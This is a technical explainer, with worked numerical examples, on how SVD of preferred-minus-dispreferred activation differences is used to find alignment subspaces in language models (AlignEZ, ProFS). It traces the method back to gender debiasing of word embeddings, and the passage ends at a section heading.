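# Finding an alignment subspace by singular value decomposition of preferred-minus-dispreferred activations

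## Activations, preference pairs and directions

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Alignment means making such a model behave as people want, for instance by giving helpful answers and declining to give harmful ones. The usual way to align a model is to train it further, but some researchers instead look for where good and bad behaviour differ inside the model and make their change there. One proposal is that they differ in an alignment subspace, defined by a few directions in the space of the model's internal numbers along which preferred and dispreferred texts differ.

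To find such directions, researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one dispreferred, and subtract the internal state produced by the dispreferred text from that produced by the preferred one. They then collect the differences in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the matrix into directions ranked by size. Two papers describe this procedure most fully. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) introduces AlignEZ, which alters the internal state as the model runs. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ProFS, which alters the model itself once.

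### What an activation is

Both methods work on transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector of *d* numbers, with *d* commonly in the thousands. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer two components add their outputs to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, uses only the vector at the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales this total and multiplies it by a final matrix to obtain a probability for every possible next token, according to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large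 Language Models* (2026).

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position. Some papers call it an embedding. Each layer has several vectors that could be read, and Adila and colleagues read the MLP output, which is what the MLP adds to the running total at that layer, rather than the total itself. They read it at the last token of the text.

The method uses the last token because attention in these models passes information only forwards. The vector at position *t* depends only on the text up to *t*, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. In a 200-token answer, the vector at token 50 is the same whatever the remaining 150 tokens are, and only the vector at token 200 depends on the whole answer.

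In principle, the last token's vector is enough to identify a whole answer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer with random initial weights and ordinary training, two different texts almost surely produce different last-token vectors. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same vector. The result is limited because two vectors count as different even if the difference is tiny.

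Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) ran a more practical test in *Rep2Text*. They trained an adapter that feeds the last-token vector to a second language model, which generates a reconstruction of the original text. It recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token passages. Recovery fell as passages grew longer, but meaning was preserved better than wording. For vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap with the original scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and topic agreement scored 0.91. This is fairly encouraging for finding an alignment subspace, since whether an answer helps, refuses or insults presumably depends more on its gist than on its exact words. However, Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream, so their result supports AlignEZ's use of the MLP output only indirectly.

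### Preference pairs and difference vectors

A preference pair consists of two texts, usually answers to one query, of which one is preferred and the other dispreferred. Adila and colleagues print two answers that illustrate the contrast. The query asks for a Twitter thread that claims to prove that global warming is a hoax. One answer complies, with a numbered thread that blames recent warming on solar activity and volcanic eruptions. The other declines to make the claim and adds that, by scientific consensus, global warming is real and human activity is a primary driver of it. (The two come from Llama-3.1-8B before and after the AlignEZ edit and did not serve as data for the method, but they have the form that a pair requires.)

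The difference vector of a pair is the preferred text's activation minus the dispreferred text's activation, at one layer. ProFS subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the vector but leaves it on the same line. Stacking the difference vectors of *K* pairs as rows gives the difference matrix *D*, with *K* rows and *d* columns, which SVD then factors.

The purpose of subtracting is to get rid of the topic. An activation carries a great deal that has no bearing on preference, such as the subject of the text and its grammar, and these may well outweigh the part of interest. Uppaal and colleagues write the activation of a toxic text as a sum of four parts:

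toxic text = frequent-word part + toxic part + context part + noise

The formula for the matching non-toxic text is the same but without the toxic part. If the context part is identical in both texts, subtraction removes it completely. This leaves the toxic part, any difference in their frequent-word parts, and the difference between their noise terms. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes the ideal pair as one that varies in a single concept, such as "men" and "women".

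Pairs of whole answers rarely differ only in the preferred quality. The two replies about global warming differ in what they assert, but one is also a long, repetitive list and the other a single sentence, so the difference vector includes length and format as well as the refusal. The problem is more serious in the ProFS data, where the two texts of a pair share only their opening words. In one pair, which begins "National netball associations have", the preferred text continues with a policy on investigations after a scandal and the rejected text with the cancellation of a tournament. Neither is toxic, and Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rejected texts are not entirely toxic. For such a pair, subtraction removes the shared topic and leaves the difference between two news stories. The method therefore needs many pairs, so that the accidental differences should scatter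 in many directions while the preference contrast recurs.

### Directions, inner products and projections

To show the geometry, suppose an activation had two entries instead of thousands, and a model produced the following values for two queries.

| Query | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 5) | (7, 1) | (3, 4) |
| B | (−2, 14) | (−5, 10) | (3, 4) |

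The activations for A are far from those for B, but the difference vector is the same, (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that represents the direction of the difference but not its size.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product of an activation with a direction of length 1 measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 for the preferred answer to A and 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 for the dispreferred answer. The answers to B also give 10 and 5. Any threshold between 5 and 10 on the inner product therefore separates the preferred answers from the dispreferred ones, which no threshold on either of the original entries would do.

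The projection of an activation onto a direction is their inner product multiplied by the direction. For (10, 5) this gives 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), with a remainder of (4, −3) at right angles to the direction. For (7, 1) the projection is (3, 4) and the remainder is again (4, −3). In this example the remainder is the topic of query A, which both answers share, so the subtraction cancelled it.

A subspace is the set of all vectors you can build by scaling and adding some given directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and so on. When the directions are at right angles, the projection onto the subspace is the sum of the projections onto each direction. The alignment subspace is the span of the SVD directions that researchers keep because they judge them to represent the contrast between preferred and dispreferred text. ProFS calls this the toxic subspace.

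Lengths and right angles depend on the inner product, and the ordinary inner product is a choice. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that averaging difference vectors requires no inner product, whereas principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD, needs one to rank directions by the variance they explain. SVD also needs one to rank directions. If we measured the second entry of every activation in units ten times smaller, the average difference would be the same displacement in new units, but SVD might rank a different direction first.

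### The linear representation hypothesis

The argument for subtraction assumed that an activation is a sum of separate parts. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 as the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis by giving each concept its own vector and treating the model's hidden state as the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. A concept that occurs in both texts of a pair then contributes the same vector to both, so subtraction cancels it. In their theoretical analysis, Adila and colleagues also assume that the concept vectors are at right angles to each other and fall into helpful, harmful and benign groups. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) call the hypothesis an idealisation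 in a plain-language account of ProFS that has the same title as the paper.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features linearly, and a weak form, in which they represent some features linearly. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circles in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature found to be nonlinear can be treated as an exception.

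Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every such claim name one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. They also separate two assertions that the literature tends to conflate. The first is that the model forms a representation of the feature, meaning that some linear function of the activation predicts the feature with an error below a stated tolerance. The second is that the model uses this representation, meaning that a specified intervention on it changes the model's output in the corresponding way. A linear function can predict the feature from information that the model never uses.

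How well a linear readout works can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear readouts distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. Something similar could happen with preference, since the contrast people label "helpful" against "harmful" may not be the one a model encodes most simply.

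For preference data, the hypothesis can fail in several ways for a given model and layer. The difference vectors from different queries may have no small subspace in common. In the numerical example, this would begin to happen if query B gave (−4, 3), which is at right angles to (3, 4). Or the vectors may share a subspace that does not separate new preferred answers from new dispreferred ones. Even a subspace that does separate them may be irrelevant to behaviour, if moving activations along it does not change the model's output.

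Evidence on related features supports the use of linear directions. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of features including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which linear readouts and interventions worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. The mathematical results that derive linear structure from how language models produce predictions apply only to the last layer, so the case for directions in earlier layers, where AlignEZ and ProFS also operate, has to rest on experiment.

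The circular representation of weekdays is also relevant to the choice between one direction and several. Lee and colleagues consider it a failure of linear representation, but Yao and colleagues consider it compatible with linearity because a feature may occupy a plane, where no single direction is sufficient. If preference were such a feature, a subspace could capture what a single average difference would miss.

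### Steering, weight editing and DPO

Steering and weight editing are two ways to use a preference contrast. Steering methods, such as AlignEZ, change activations while the model runs and leave its weights, the numbers set in training, unchanged. In the numerical example, adding 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the dispreferred activation (7, 1) gives (10, 5). Weight editing changes the weights once, and the edited model then runs with no extra computation. ProFS edits the MLP weights to remove the toxic directions from the MLP layers' output.

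Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the weights on preference pairs in many small steps. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, using a copy of the original model as the reference. DPO does not require identifying a direction.

AlignEZ and ProFS have to identify an alignment subspace, but SVD ranks directions only by how much of the difference between preferred and dispreferred activations lies along them. A large difference may come from length, format or subject matter. Both methods therefore depend on whether the main directions of difference separate preferred from dispreferred behaviour, which is an empirical question.

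## What the singular vectors of the difference matrix mean

SVD factors the *K* by *d* difference matrix *D* into three matrices:

D = U S Vᵀ

The superscript ᵀ marks a transpose, which turns rows into columns. The columns of *V* are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Each has *d* entries, so it is a direction in activation space, and each has length 1 and lies at right angles to the others. *S* has the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *U* has one row per pair, and its columns also have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. For the difference vector xᵢ of pair *i*, the factorisation amounts to

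xᵢ = s₁uᵢ₁v₁ + s₂uᵢ₂v₂ + …

All the pairs share the same directions and differ only in their coefficients. The coefficient sⱼuᵢⱼ is the inner product of xᵢ with vⱼ.

If the matrix had pairs as columns instead of rows, the directions in activation space would be the columns of *U*. Adila and colleagues transpose their matrices and use *V* and Vᵀ rather loosely, but they take inner products between their directions and activations, so the directions must have *d* entries. In the notation used here, those are the right singular vectors.

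### What SVD maximises

Take any direction *w* of length 1. Multiplying *D* by *w* gives a list of *K* inner products, one per pair, and the sum of their squares is wᵀDᵀDw. If we substitute U S Vᵀ for *D*, the matrix *U* cancels, because its columns have length 1 and lie at right angles. This leaves

wᵀDᵀDw = s₁²(v₁·w)² + s₂²(v₂·w)² + …

The squares (vⱼ·w)² add up to at most 1, because *w* has length 1. The right-hand side therefore cannot exceed s₁², and it reaches s₁² when *w* = v₁. So the first right singular vector is the direction along which the squared projections of the difference vectors have the largest sum. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) starts from the same property to examine what happens when SVD is applied without first subtracting the mean from the data.

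The second vector, v₂, has the largest sum of squares among the directions orthogonal to v₁, and each later vector has the largest among the directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the difference vectors. Dividing sⱼ² by this total gives the energy share of vⱼ, and the energy share of a subspace spanned by several of these vectors is the sum of their shares. By Pythagoras, the subspace that captures the most squared length also leaves the smallest squared remainder, so the first *k* right singular vectors span the *k*-dimensional subspace that best fits the difference vectors.

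Squaring removes the sign of each projection, so differences of −3 and 3 along a direction both add 9 to the sum. But the sign determines whether the direction orders a pair correctly. The order is correct if the inner product of the difference vector with the direction is positive, which means that the preferred text's activation extends further along the direction than the dispreferred text's. The direction with the largest sum of squares can therefore still order the pairs no better than chance.

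### The mean difference and the spread around it

To see when this happens, write each difference vector as the mean difference *m* plus a deviation, xᵢ = m + rᵢ, where the deviations average to zero. The matrix DᵀD is the sum over pairs of the outer products xᵢxᵢᵀ. (The outer product of a vector with itself is the *d* by *d* table of all products of two of its entries.) Each outer product expands into four terms:

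xᵢxᵢᵀ = mmᵀ + mrᵢᵀ + rᵢmᵀ + rᵢrᵢᵀ

When we average over the pairs, the two middle terms vanish because the deviations average to zero. The result is

DᵀD / K = mmᵀ + C

where *C*, the average of the rᵢrᵢᵀ, is the covariance matrix of the differences. The identity is standard. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, derives it for data in general and credits Cadima and Jolliffe with the only earlier study he knew of that compared the directions obtained from the two sides. Gordon, Cerezo and colleagues (2022), in *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis*, extend it to data points with unequal weights.

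For a single direction *w*, the identity reduces to a familiar fact about averages:

mean squared projection = (m·w)² + variance of the projections along w

SVD ranks each direction *w* by the sum of (m·w)² and the variance along *w*. The first term is large when the pairs consistently differ with the same sign along *w*, and the variance is large when the differences vary widely in size or sign. A high-ranking direction may therefore reflect either a consistent difference or a widely varying one.

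The mean difference does not isolate preference either. If the preferred answers in a dataset are usually longer than the dispreferred ones, length contributes to *m* just as helpfulness does. The identity separates what recurs across pairs from what varies, but whether the recurring part coincides with preference depends on the choice of pairs.

### Two numerical examples

Suppose activations have two entries. The first tracks whether an answer refuses a harmful request, and the second tracks the answer's length. Four pairs have the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). The preferred answer refuses slightly more in every pair, but it is much longer in two pairs and much shorter in the other two.

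The squares of the first entries add up to 4 and those of the second entries to 36. The products of the two entries are 3, −3, 3 and −3, which add up to 0. Therefore

DᵀD = diag(4, 36)

where diag denotes a matrix with these entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The singular values are the square roots of 36 and 4, namely 6 and 2. The first right singular vector is (0, 1), the length axis, with 36/40 = 90% of the energy. The refusal axis (1, 0) comes second with 10%. Along the length axis, the four differences are 3, −3, 3 and −3, so it orders only half the pairs correctly. Along the refusal axis they are all 1, so it orders every pair correctly. A researcher who kept only the first singular vector would have 90% of the energy and no information about preference.

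Splitting DᵀD/4 into mmᵀ + C shows why. The mean difference is (1, 0), so mmᵀ = diag(1, 0). The deviations from the mean are (0, 3) and (0, −3), twice each, so C = diag(0, 9). The sum is DᵀD/4 = diag(1, 9).

If the two contrasts swap sizes, the differences become (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then DᵀD = diag(36, 4), with mmᵀ = diag(9, 0) and C = diag(0, 1). SVD ranks the refusal axis first with 90% of the energy, and this axis orders all four pairs correctly. The table compares this strong-contrast example with the weak-contrast one above.

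| Example | Direction | Projections of the differences | Squared mean + variance | Energy share | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak contrast | Refusal axis | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0 | 10% | 4 of 4 |
| Weak contrast | Length axis | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 + 9 | 90% | 2 of 4 |
| Strong contrast | Refusal axis | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 + 0 | 90% | 4 of 4 |
| Strong contrast | Length axis | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 + 1 | 10% | 2 of 4 |

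Both examples have the same singular values and energy shares, so a report that the first direction holds 90% of the energy would fit either one.

### When the mean direction ranks first

The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of DᵀD, which are the directions that multiplication by this matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are the squared singular values. In both examples the mean difference also lies along an eigenvector of *C*. Gordon and colleagues prove that in any such case the two sides of the identity have the same eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue that belongs to the direction of *m* is larger on the side that includes the mean, by the squared length of *m*. SVD therefore ranks the direction of *m* first exactly when

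|m|² + variance along m > largest variance along any direction at right angles to m

In the weak-contrast example, the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 9. In the strong-contrast example, the left side is 9 + 0 and the right side is 1. If the two sides are equal, as for the differences (2, 2) and (2, −2), every direction in the plane has the same energy, so SVD could return any of them as the first singular vector.

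In real data, the mean difference will usually lie at an angle to the directions of greatest variation. For example, the differences (5, 7), (5, −1), (5, 7) and (5, −1) have mean (5, 3), and their second coordinates lie 4 above or below that mean. DᵀD divided by 4 has diagonal entries of 25 and off-diagonal entries of 15. The first right singular vector is (0.71, 0.71), with 80% of the energy, while the mean difference has the direction (0.86, 0.51). The singular vector is tilted from the mean towards the second axis, along which the pairs vary. It still orders all four pairs correctly, but part of the mean difference lies along the second singular vector, (0.71, −0.71), which orders only two of them correctly.

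A formula that Kim and You take from earlier work on matrix eigenvalues gives the size of the tilt. Use the eigenvectors of *C* as axes, and let mᵢ be the mean difference along axis *i*, cᵢ the variance along it, and λ₁ the squared first singular value divided by *K*. If the variances are all different and no mᵢ is zero, then the entry of v₁ along axis *i* is proportional to

mᵢ / (λ₁ − cᵢ)

In the tilted example, λ₁ is 40 and the two entries are 5/(40 − 0) and 3/(40 − 16), which both equal 0.125. A larger variance makes the denominator smaller, so the first singular vector exaggerates the part of the mean difference that lies where the pairs vary most. If answer length varies a lot and the preferred answers are slightly longer on average, SVD will give length more weight than the mean difference does.

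Kim and You also prove a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the angle. In terms of variances, it amounts to

cos²(v₁, m) ≥ 1 − (c_max − c_min) / |m|²

where cos(v₁, m) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and c_max and c_min are the largest and smallest variances along any direction. (With no more pairs than activation dimensions, c_min is zero.) To guarantee a cosine of 0.9, the squared length of the mean difference must be about 5.3 times the gap between the variances. The bound is cautious. In the tilted example it guarantees a squared cosine of only 0.53, while the true value is 0.94. In the weak-contrast example the right-hand side is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

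They remark that their condition becomes easier to satisfy as the number of data points grows. This is misleading because the condition uses squared singular values, which generally grow in proportion to the number of data points too. Dividing by that number to get variances removes the advantage. A million pairs with the same differences as the weak-contrast example would still put 90% of the energy on the length axis. More pairs help against accidental differences that scatter, but not against a single nuisance, such as length, that varies strongly from pair to pair.

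### Directions beyond the first

The matrix mmᵀ maps every vector to a multiple of *m*, so the consistent part of the differences accounts for at most one dimension. Honeine shows that removing the mean never raises an eigenvalue and never lowers it below the next eigenvalue in the original list. If a difference matrix has five large singular values, at least four large ones therefore remain after we remove the mean, and they reflect variation between pairs.

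That variation may still concern preference. Suppose that two pairs contrast a refusal with compliance, each with difference (2, 0), and two others contrast a polite answer with a rude one, each with difference (0, 1). Then DᵀD = diag(8, 2), so SVD returns a refusal axis with 80% of the energy and a politeness axis with 20%. The mean difference, (1, 0.5), combines the two axes and orders all four pairs correctly, while either axis alone leaves two pairs tied. However, editing along the mean difference changes refusal and politeness together in a fixed ratio of two to one, whereas the two singular vectors allow separate changes.

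In other cases the mean difference misses the contrast. If preference were a feature occupying a plane, like the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, the differences could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their mean is zero, but SVD would find the plane if the activations in each pair differed less along other directions. No single direction scores the preferred activation higher in all four pairs, so the plane would be useful only to a method that uses the whole plane.

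The covariance matrix contains both meaningful and nuisance variation, and we can't tell them apart by their singular values. The main reason to hope that a subspace improves on the mean difference is that it can capture more of the meaningful variation, and the main risk is that it also captures the nuisance variation. Keeping more singular vectors makes the subspace more likely to include the consistent contrast. In the weak-contrast example, keeping both vectors recovers the refusal axis but also includes the length axis.

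### Flipped labels and undetermined signs

If an annotator marks the wrong text of a pair as preferred, the difference vector xᵢ becomes −xᵢ. Its contribution to DᵀD is still xᵢxᵢᵀ, because (−xᵢ)(−xᵢ)ᵀ = xᵢxᵢᵀ. The singular values and right singular vectors therefore stay the same, and only row *i* of *U* changes sign. The same holds for any number of flips. Uppaal and colleagues give this derivation to explain why ProFS kept working when they flipped as many as half the labels.

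ProFS is only approximately invariant to flipped labels, because it first removes the average activation of the non-toxic texts, and a flipped label adds a toxic text to that average. The effect is probably small, since Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-2's average toxic and non-toxic activations point in almost the same direction.

The mean difference does depend on the labels. If a random fraction *p* of them is wrong, the expected mean difference shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its true value, which is zero when half are wrong. Wrong labels can also change its direction. Flipping the second and fourth pairs of the strong-contrast example gives the differences (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). DᵀD is still diag(36, 4), but the mean difference is now (0, 1), which lies along the length axis.

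These flipped differences are the weak-contrast example with the two axes exchanged, so the same DᵀD fits two explanations of the data. Either refusal is the real preference and half the labels are wrong, or all the labels are correct, people prefer slightly longer answers, and refusal varies independently of preference. SVD returns the refusal axis first in both cases. It resists label errors and fails in the weak-contrast example for the same reason, because it uses which texts form a pair but not which of them is preferred.

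Gordon and colleagues describe the same property for data in general. They show that principal component analysis (PCA) without subtracting the average is equivalent to ordinary PCA on a dataset to which the negative of every data point has been added. For preference data, this means entering every pair twice, once as labeled and once with its labels swapped. They illustrate this with images of handwritten digits, where negating an image turns a white digit black. PCA without subtracting the average finds nearly the same components as ordinary PCA but doesn't retain whether the digits were white or black.

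Even with perfect labels, SVD does not determine which end of a direction is preferred. Flipping the signs of both vⱼ and the matching column of *U* leaves their product unchanged, so vⱼ and −vⱼ are equally valid, and which one a researcher gets depends on the software. The sign does not affect ProFS, which removes a direction using the matrix vⱼvⱼᵀ, because that matrix is the same for both signs. But the sign can decide the outcome of steering, since adding a refusal direction with the wrong sign would make a model comply.

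Researchers therefore have to add a sign rule. One simple rule is to reverse vⱼ if its inner product with the mean difference is negative. This rule uses the labels only to choose between two signs, so it tolerates labelling errors as long as the correctly labelled pairs outweigh the mislabelled ones. In the strong-contrast example, flipping one of the four labels reduces the inner product of the refusal axis with the mean difference from 3 to 1.5, which is still positive.

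In the weak-contrast example, the first singular vector has an inner product of exactly 0 with the mean difference, so the rule gives no answer. This is a useful warning, and dividing (m·vⱼ)² by the mean squared projection along vⱼ turns it into a measurement. The ratio is 1 if every pair differs by the same amount in the same direction along vⱼ. In the tilted example, it is 0.8 for the first singular vector and 0.2 for the second. If the labels were random, it would average 1/K for K pairs, or 0.002 for 500 pairs. This baseline is easy to apply because reshuffling the labels within pairs doesn't change the singular vectors.

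Adila and colleagues instead keep all the right singular vectors and sort them for each query by the sign of their cosine with the query's activation, calling one group helpful and the other harmful. Reversing a singular vector reverses the sign of its cosine, which moves the vector to the other group unless the cosine is zero. The sorting therefore depends on a sign that SVD leaves arbitrary, and it doesn't use the preference labels.

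### Three operations called centring

Researchers use the word centring for three operations that have quite different effects on a difference matrix.

In statistics, centering usually means subtracting the average row from every row. Applied to *D*, this subtracts *m* from every difference vector and leaves the deviations rᵢ, so SVD finds the eigenvectors of *C* alone. In the strong-contrast example, the rows become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The refusal contrast disappears because it was the same in every pair, and SVD returns the length axis with 100% of the energy.

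This mistake is easy to make because ordinary PCA includes subtracting the average, and software often does it by default. Kim and You note that R's covariance function does so, while an analyst who calls SVD directly has to subtract the average by hand. They regard omitting this step as an error, which is correct for PCA. Their example uses measurements of flowers, which have no meaningful zero point, and the aim is to see how the flowers differ from one another. But a difference vector of zero means that the model's activations for the two texts are the same, so the distance of the average difference from zero is the consistent contrast itself.

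On ordinary data, centring often matters less than one would expect. In Kim and You's flower example, the pictures with and without centring were similar, although most of the points moved somewhat. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) offers an explanation: the first direction from uncentred data is often almost parallel to the average, and the directions after it then nearly match those from centred data. Someone who wants to describe variation doesn't need that first direction, but in a difference matrix it may be the only useful one.

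A second operation centres each pair on its own midpoint. Query A in the earlier example had the activations (10, 5) and (7, 1), whose midpoint is (8.5, 3). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (1.5, 2) for the preferred answer and (−1.5, −2) for the dispreferred one, which are plus and minus half of the difference vector (3, 4). If we stack these halves for all the pairs in a matrix with 2*K* rows, each pair contributes

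(xᵢ/2)(xᵢ/2)ᵀ + (−xᵢ/2)(−xᵢ/2)ᵀ = xᵢxᵢᵀ / 2

The sum over pairs is DᵀD / 2, so the right singular vectors and energy shares are exactly those of *D*. The 2*K* rows already average to zero, so subtracting their mean changes nothing. Ordinary PCA on activations centred pair by pair is therefore the same as SVD of the uncentred difference matrix, and it preserves the consistent contrast.

ProFS uses the word in a third sense. Uppaal and colleagues compute the average activation μ of the non-toxic texts, which is an average of activations and not of differences. They then remove from every difference vector its projection onto μ:

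xᵢ − (xᵢ·μ / |μ|²) μ

This removes each row's component along one direction, whereas subtracting *m* removes the same vector from every row. It helps if μ lies along the length axis, because the differences in the weak-contrast example all become (1, 0) and SVD then ranks the refusal axis first instead of second. If μ lies along the refusal axis, the operation deletes the contrast that the method is meant to find. The table shows the result of each operation on the strong-contrast example.

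| Operation | Rows that SVD receives | First singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1), (3, −1), … | Refusal axis |
| Subtract the mean difference | (0, 1), (0, −1), … | Length axis |
| Centre each pair on its midpoint | ±(1.5, 0.5), ±(1.5, −0.5), … | Refusal axis |
| Project out μ, if μ lies along the length axis | (3, 0), (3, 0), … | Refusal axis |
| Project out μ, if μ lies along the refusal axis | (0, 1), (0, −1), … | Length axis |

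AlignEZ applies SVD to the raw differences and uses none of these operations. Uppaal and colleagues consider projecting out μ essential, because μ seems to represent punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and", which a model needs in order to write at all. When they skipped the projection on GPT-2, toxicity fell further, from 26.8% to 9.9%, but the model began to produce nonsense, and its perplexity (how poorly it predicts ordinary text) rose from 32.5 to 94.9. This suggests that subtraction within pairs does not cancel the frequent-word part of the activations, since otherwise projecting out μ would have made little difference.

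Uppaal and colleagues state that μ numerically equals the first singular vector of the uncentred difference matrix, and an appendix describes their method as removing that vector to eliminate μ. But the measurements they cite are of the toxic and non-toxic activations separately, not of the difference matrix. In each set, the average activation overlapped almost perfectly with the first singular vector. This is expected of raw activations with a large common average, but subtraction removes much of that average from the difference matrix. Removing the difference matrix's first singular vector is safe only if that vector is μ, and in the strong-contrast example it is the refusal axis instead.

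## The origin in debiasing word embeddings

The idea of applying SVD to differences between paired texts comes from research on gender stereotypes in word embeddings. A word embedding gives every word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Differences between these vectors often correspond to relations, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in an embedding of Google News articles, "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They set out to find the directions that encode gender and remove them from words that should be neutral. Adila and colleagues describe the subspace step of AlignEZ as an adaptation of this method.

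### Ten pairs and one direction

The embedding has 300 dimensions, and Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. They chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. A single pair would be unreliable because words have several uses. "Man", for instance, can also be a verb or an exclamation.

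They checked the pairs against human judgement. Crowd workers listed words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a stereotypical association, such as "sewing". These words were then classified by which member of each pair they were closer to. Using "she" and "he", the classifications matched the crowd's for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. Across all ten pairs, agreement ranged from 75% to 93%.

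To find the gender subspace, the algorithm subtracts from each word vector the midpoint of its pair. It then averages the outer products of the two deviations within each pair, adds up the results in a matrix *C*, and applies SVD to *C*. This is the pair-by-pair centring that gives the same directions as SVD of the raw differences. Because the algorithm averages the two outer products instead of adding them, *C* equals DᵀD/4 instead of DᵀD/2, which means that

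C = V (S²/4) Vᵀ

The singular values of *C* are already squares, so anyone who computes energy shares from *C* should not square them again.

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote the formula for sets of any size so that it could also handle racial or religious bias. For a set of *n* words, the sum of the outer products of the deviations from the mean equals 1/n times the sum of the outer products of all pairwise differences, so larger sets also reduce to differences between words.

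One principal component explained more than half of the variance in the ten differences, each scaled to length 1. For vectors of length 1, the energy share of a direction is the average squared cosine of its angle with them, so a share above one half means that the ten differences point along roughly the same line. Ten random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each component has a share of around one tenth. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that a single direction, *g*, captures most of gender in the embedding, although their algorithms also accept a subspace of several dimensions.

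### Neutralising and equalising

The next step requires a list of words that may keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues selected 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words from the full vocabulary of three million. They treated all other words as neutral.

Neutralising removes the projection of a neutral word onto the gender subspace and rescales the rest to length 1:

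w → (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

where w_B is the projection. Equalising adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. If μ is the midpoint of the pair and ν is the part of μ outside the gender subspace, each word becomes

w → ν + √(1 − |ν|²) · (w_B − μ_B) / |w_B − μ_B|

For example, suppose that vectors have three entries, for gender, childcare and old age, and that "babysit" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Neutralising sets the gender entry to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling then gives (0, 1, 0). If "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "grandfather" is (0, 0.28, 0.96), "babysit" is still closer to "grandmother", because those two vectors also differ in the childcare entry.

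Equalising removes that difference. The midpoint of the grandparents is (0.3, 0.46, 0.72), so ν is (0, 0.46, 0.72), with a squared length of 0.73. Each grandparent's new vector is ν with its gender entry changed from 0 to plus or minus √0.27, or about 0.52.

| Stage | babysit | grandmother | grandfather | Inner product of babysit with grandmother | With grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.87 | 0.22 |
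| After neutralising | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| After equalising | (0, 1, 0) | (0.52, 0.46, 0.72) | (−0.52, 0.46, 0.72) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Subtracting the midpoint matters here too, because "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the gender direction in the Google News embedding. Rescaling them without this subtraction would give them the same vector.

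To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies to she/he from the embedding and asked crowd workers which ones reflected stereotypes. The edit reduced the share from 19% to 6% and changed scores on three standard tests of embedding quality by less than half a point. The stable scores are good evidence that the edit does little damage, but the drop in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence that the bias has gone, because the analogy method selects pairs that differ along the she–he direction, which is nearly the direction that the edit removes.

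### From word vectors to a language model

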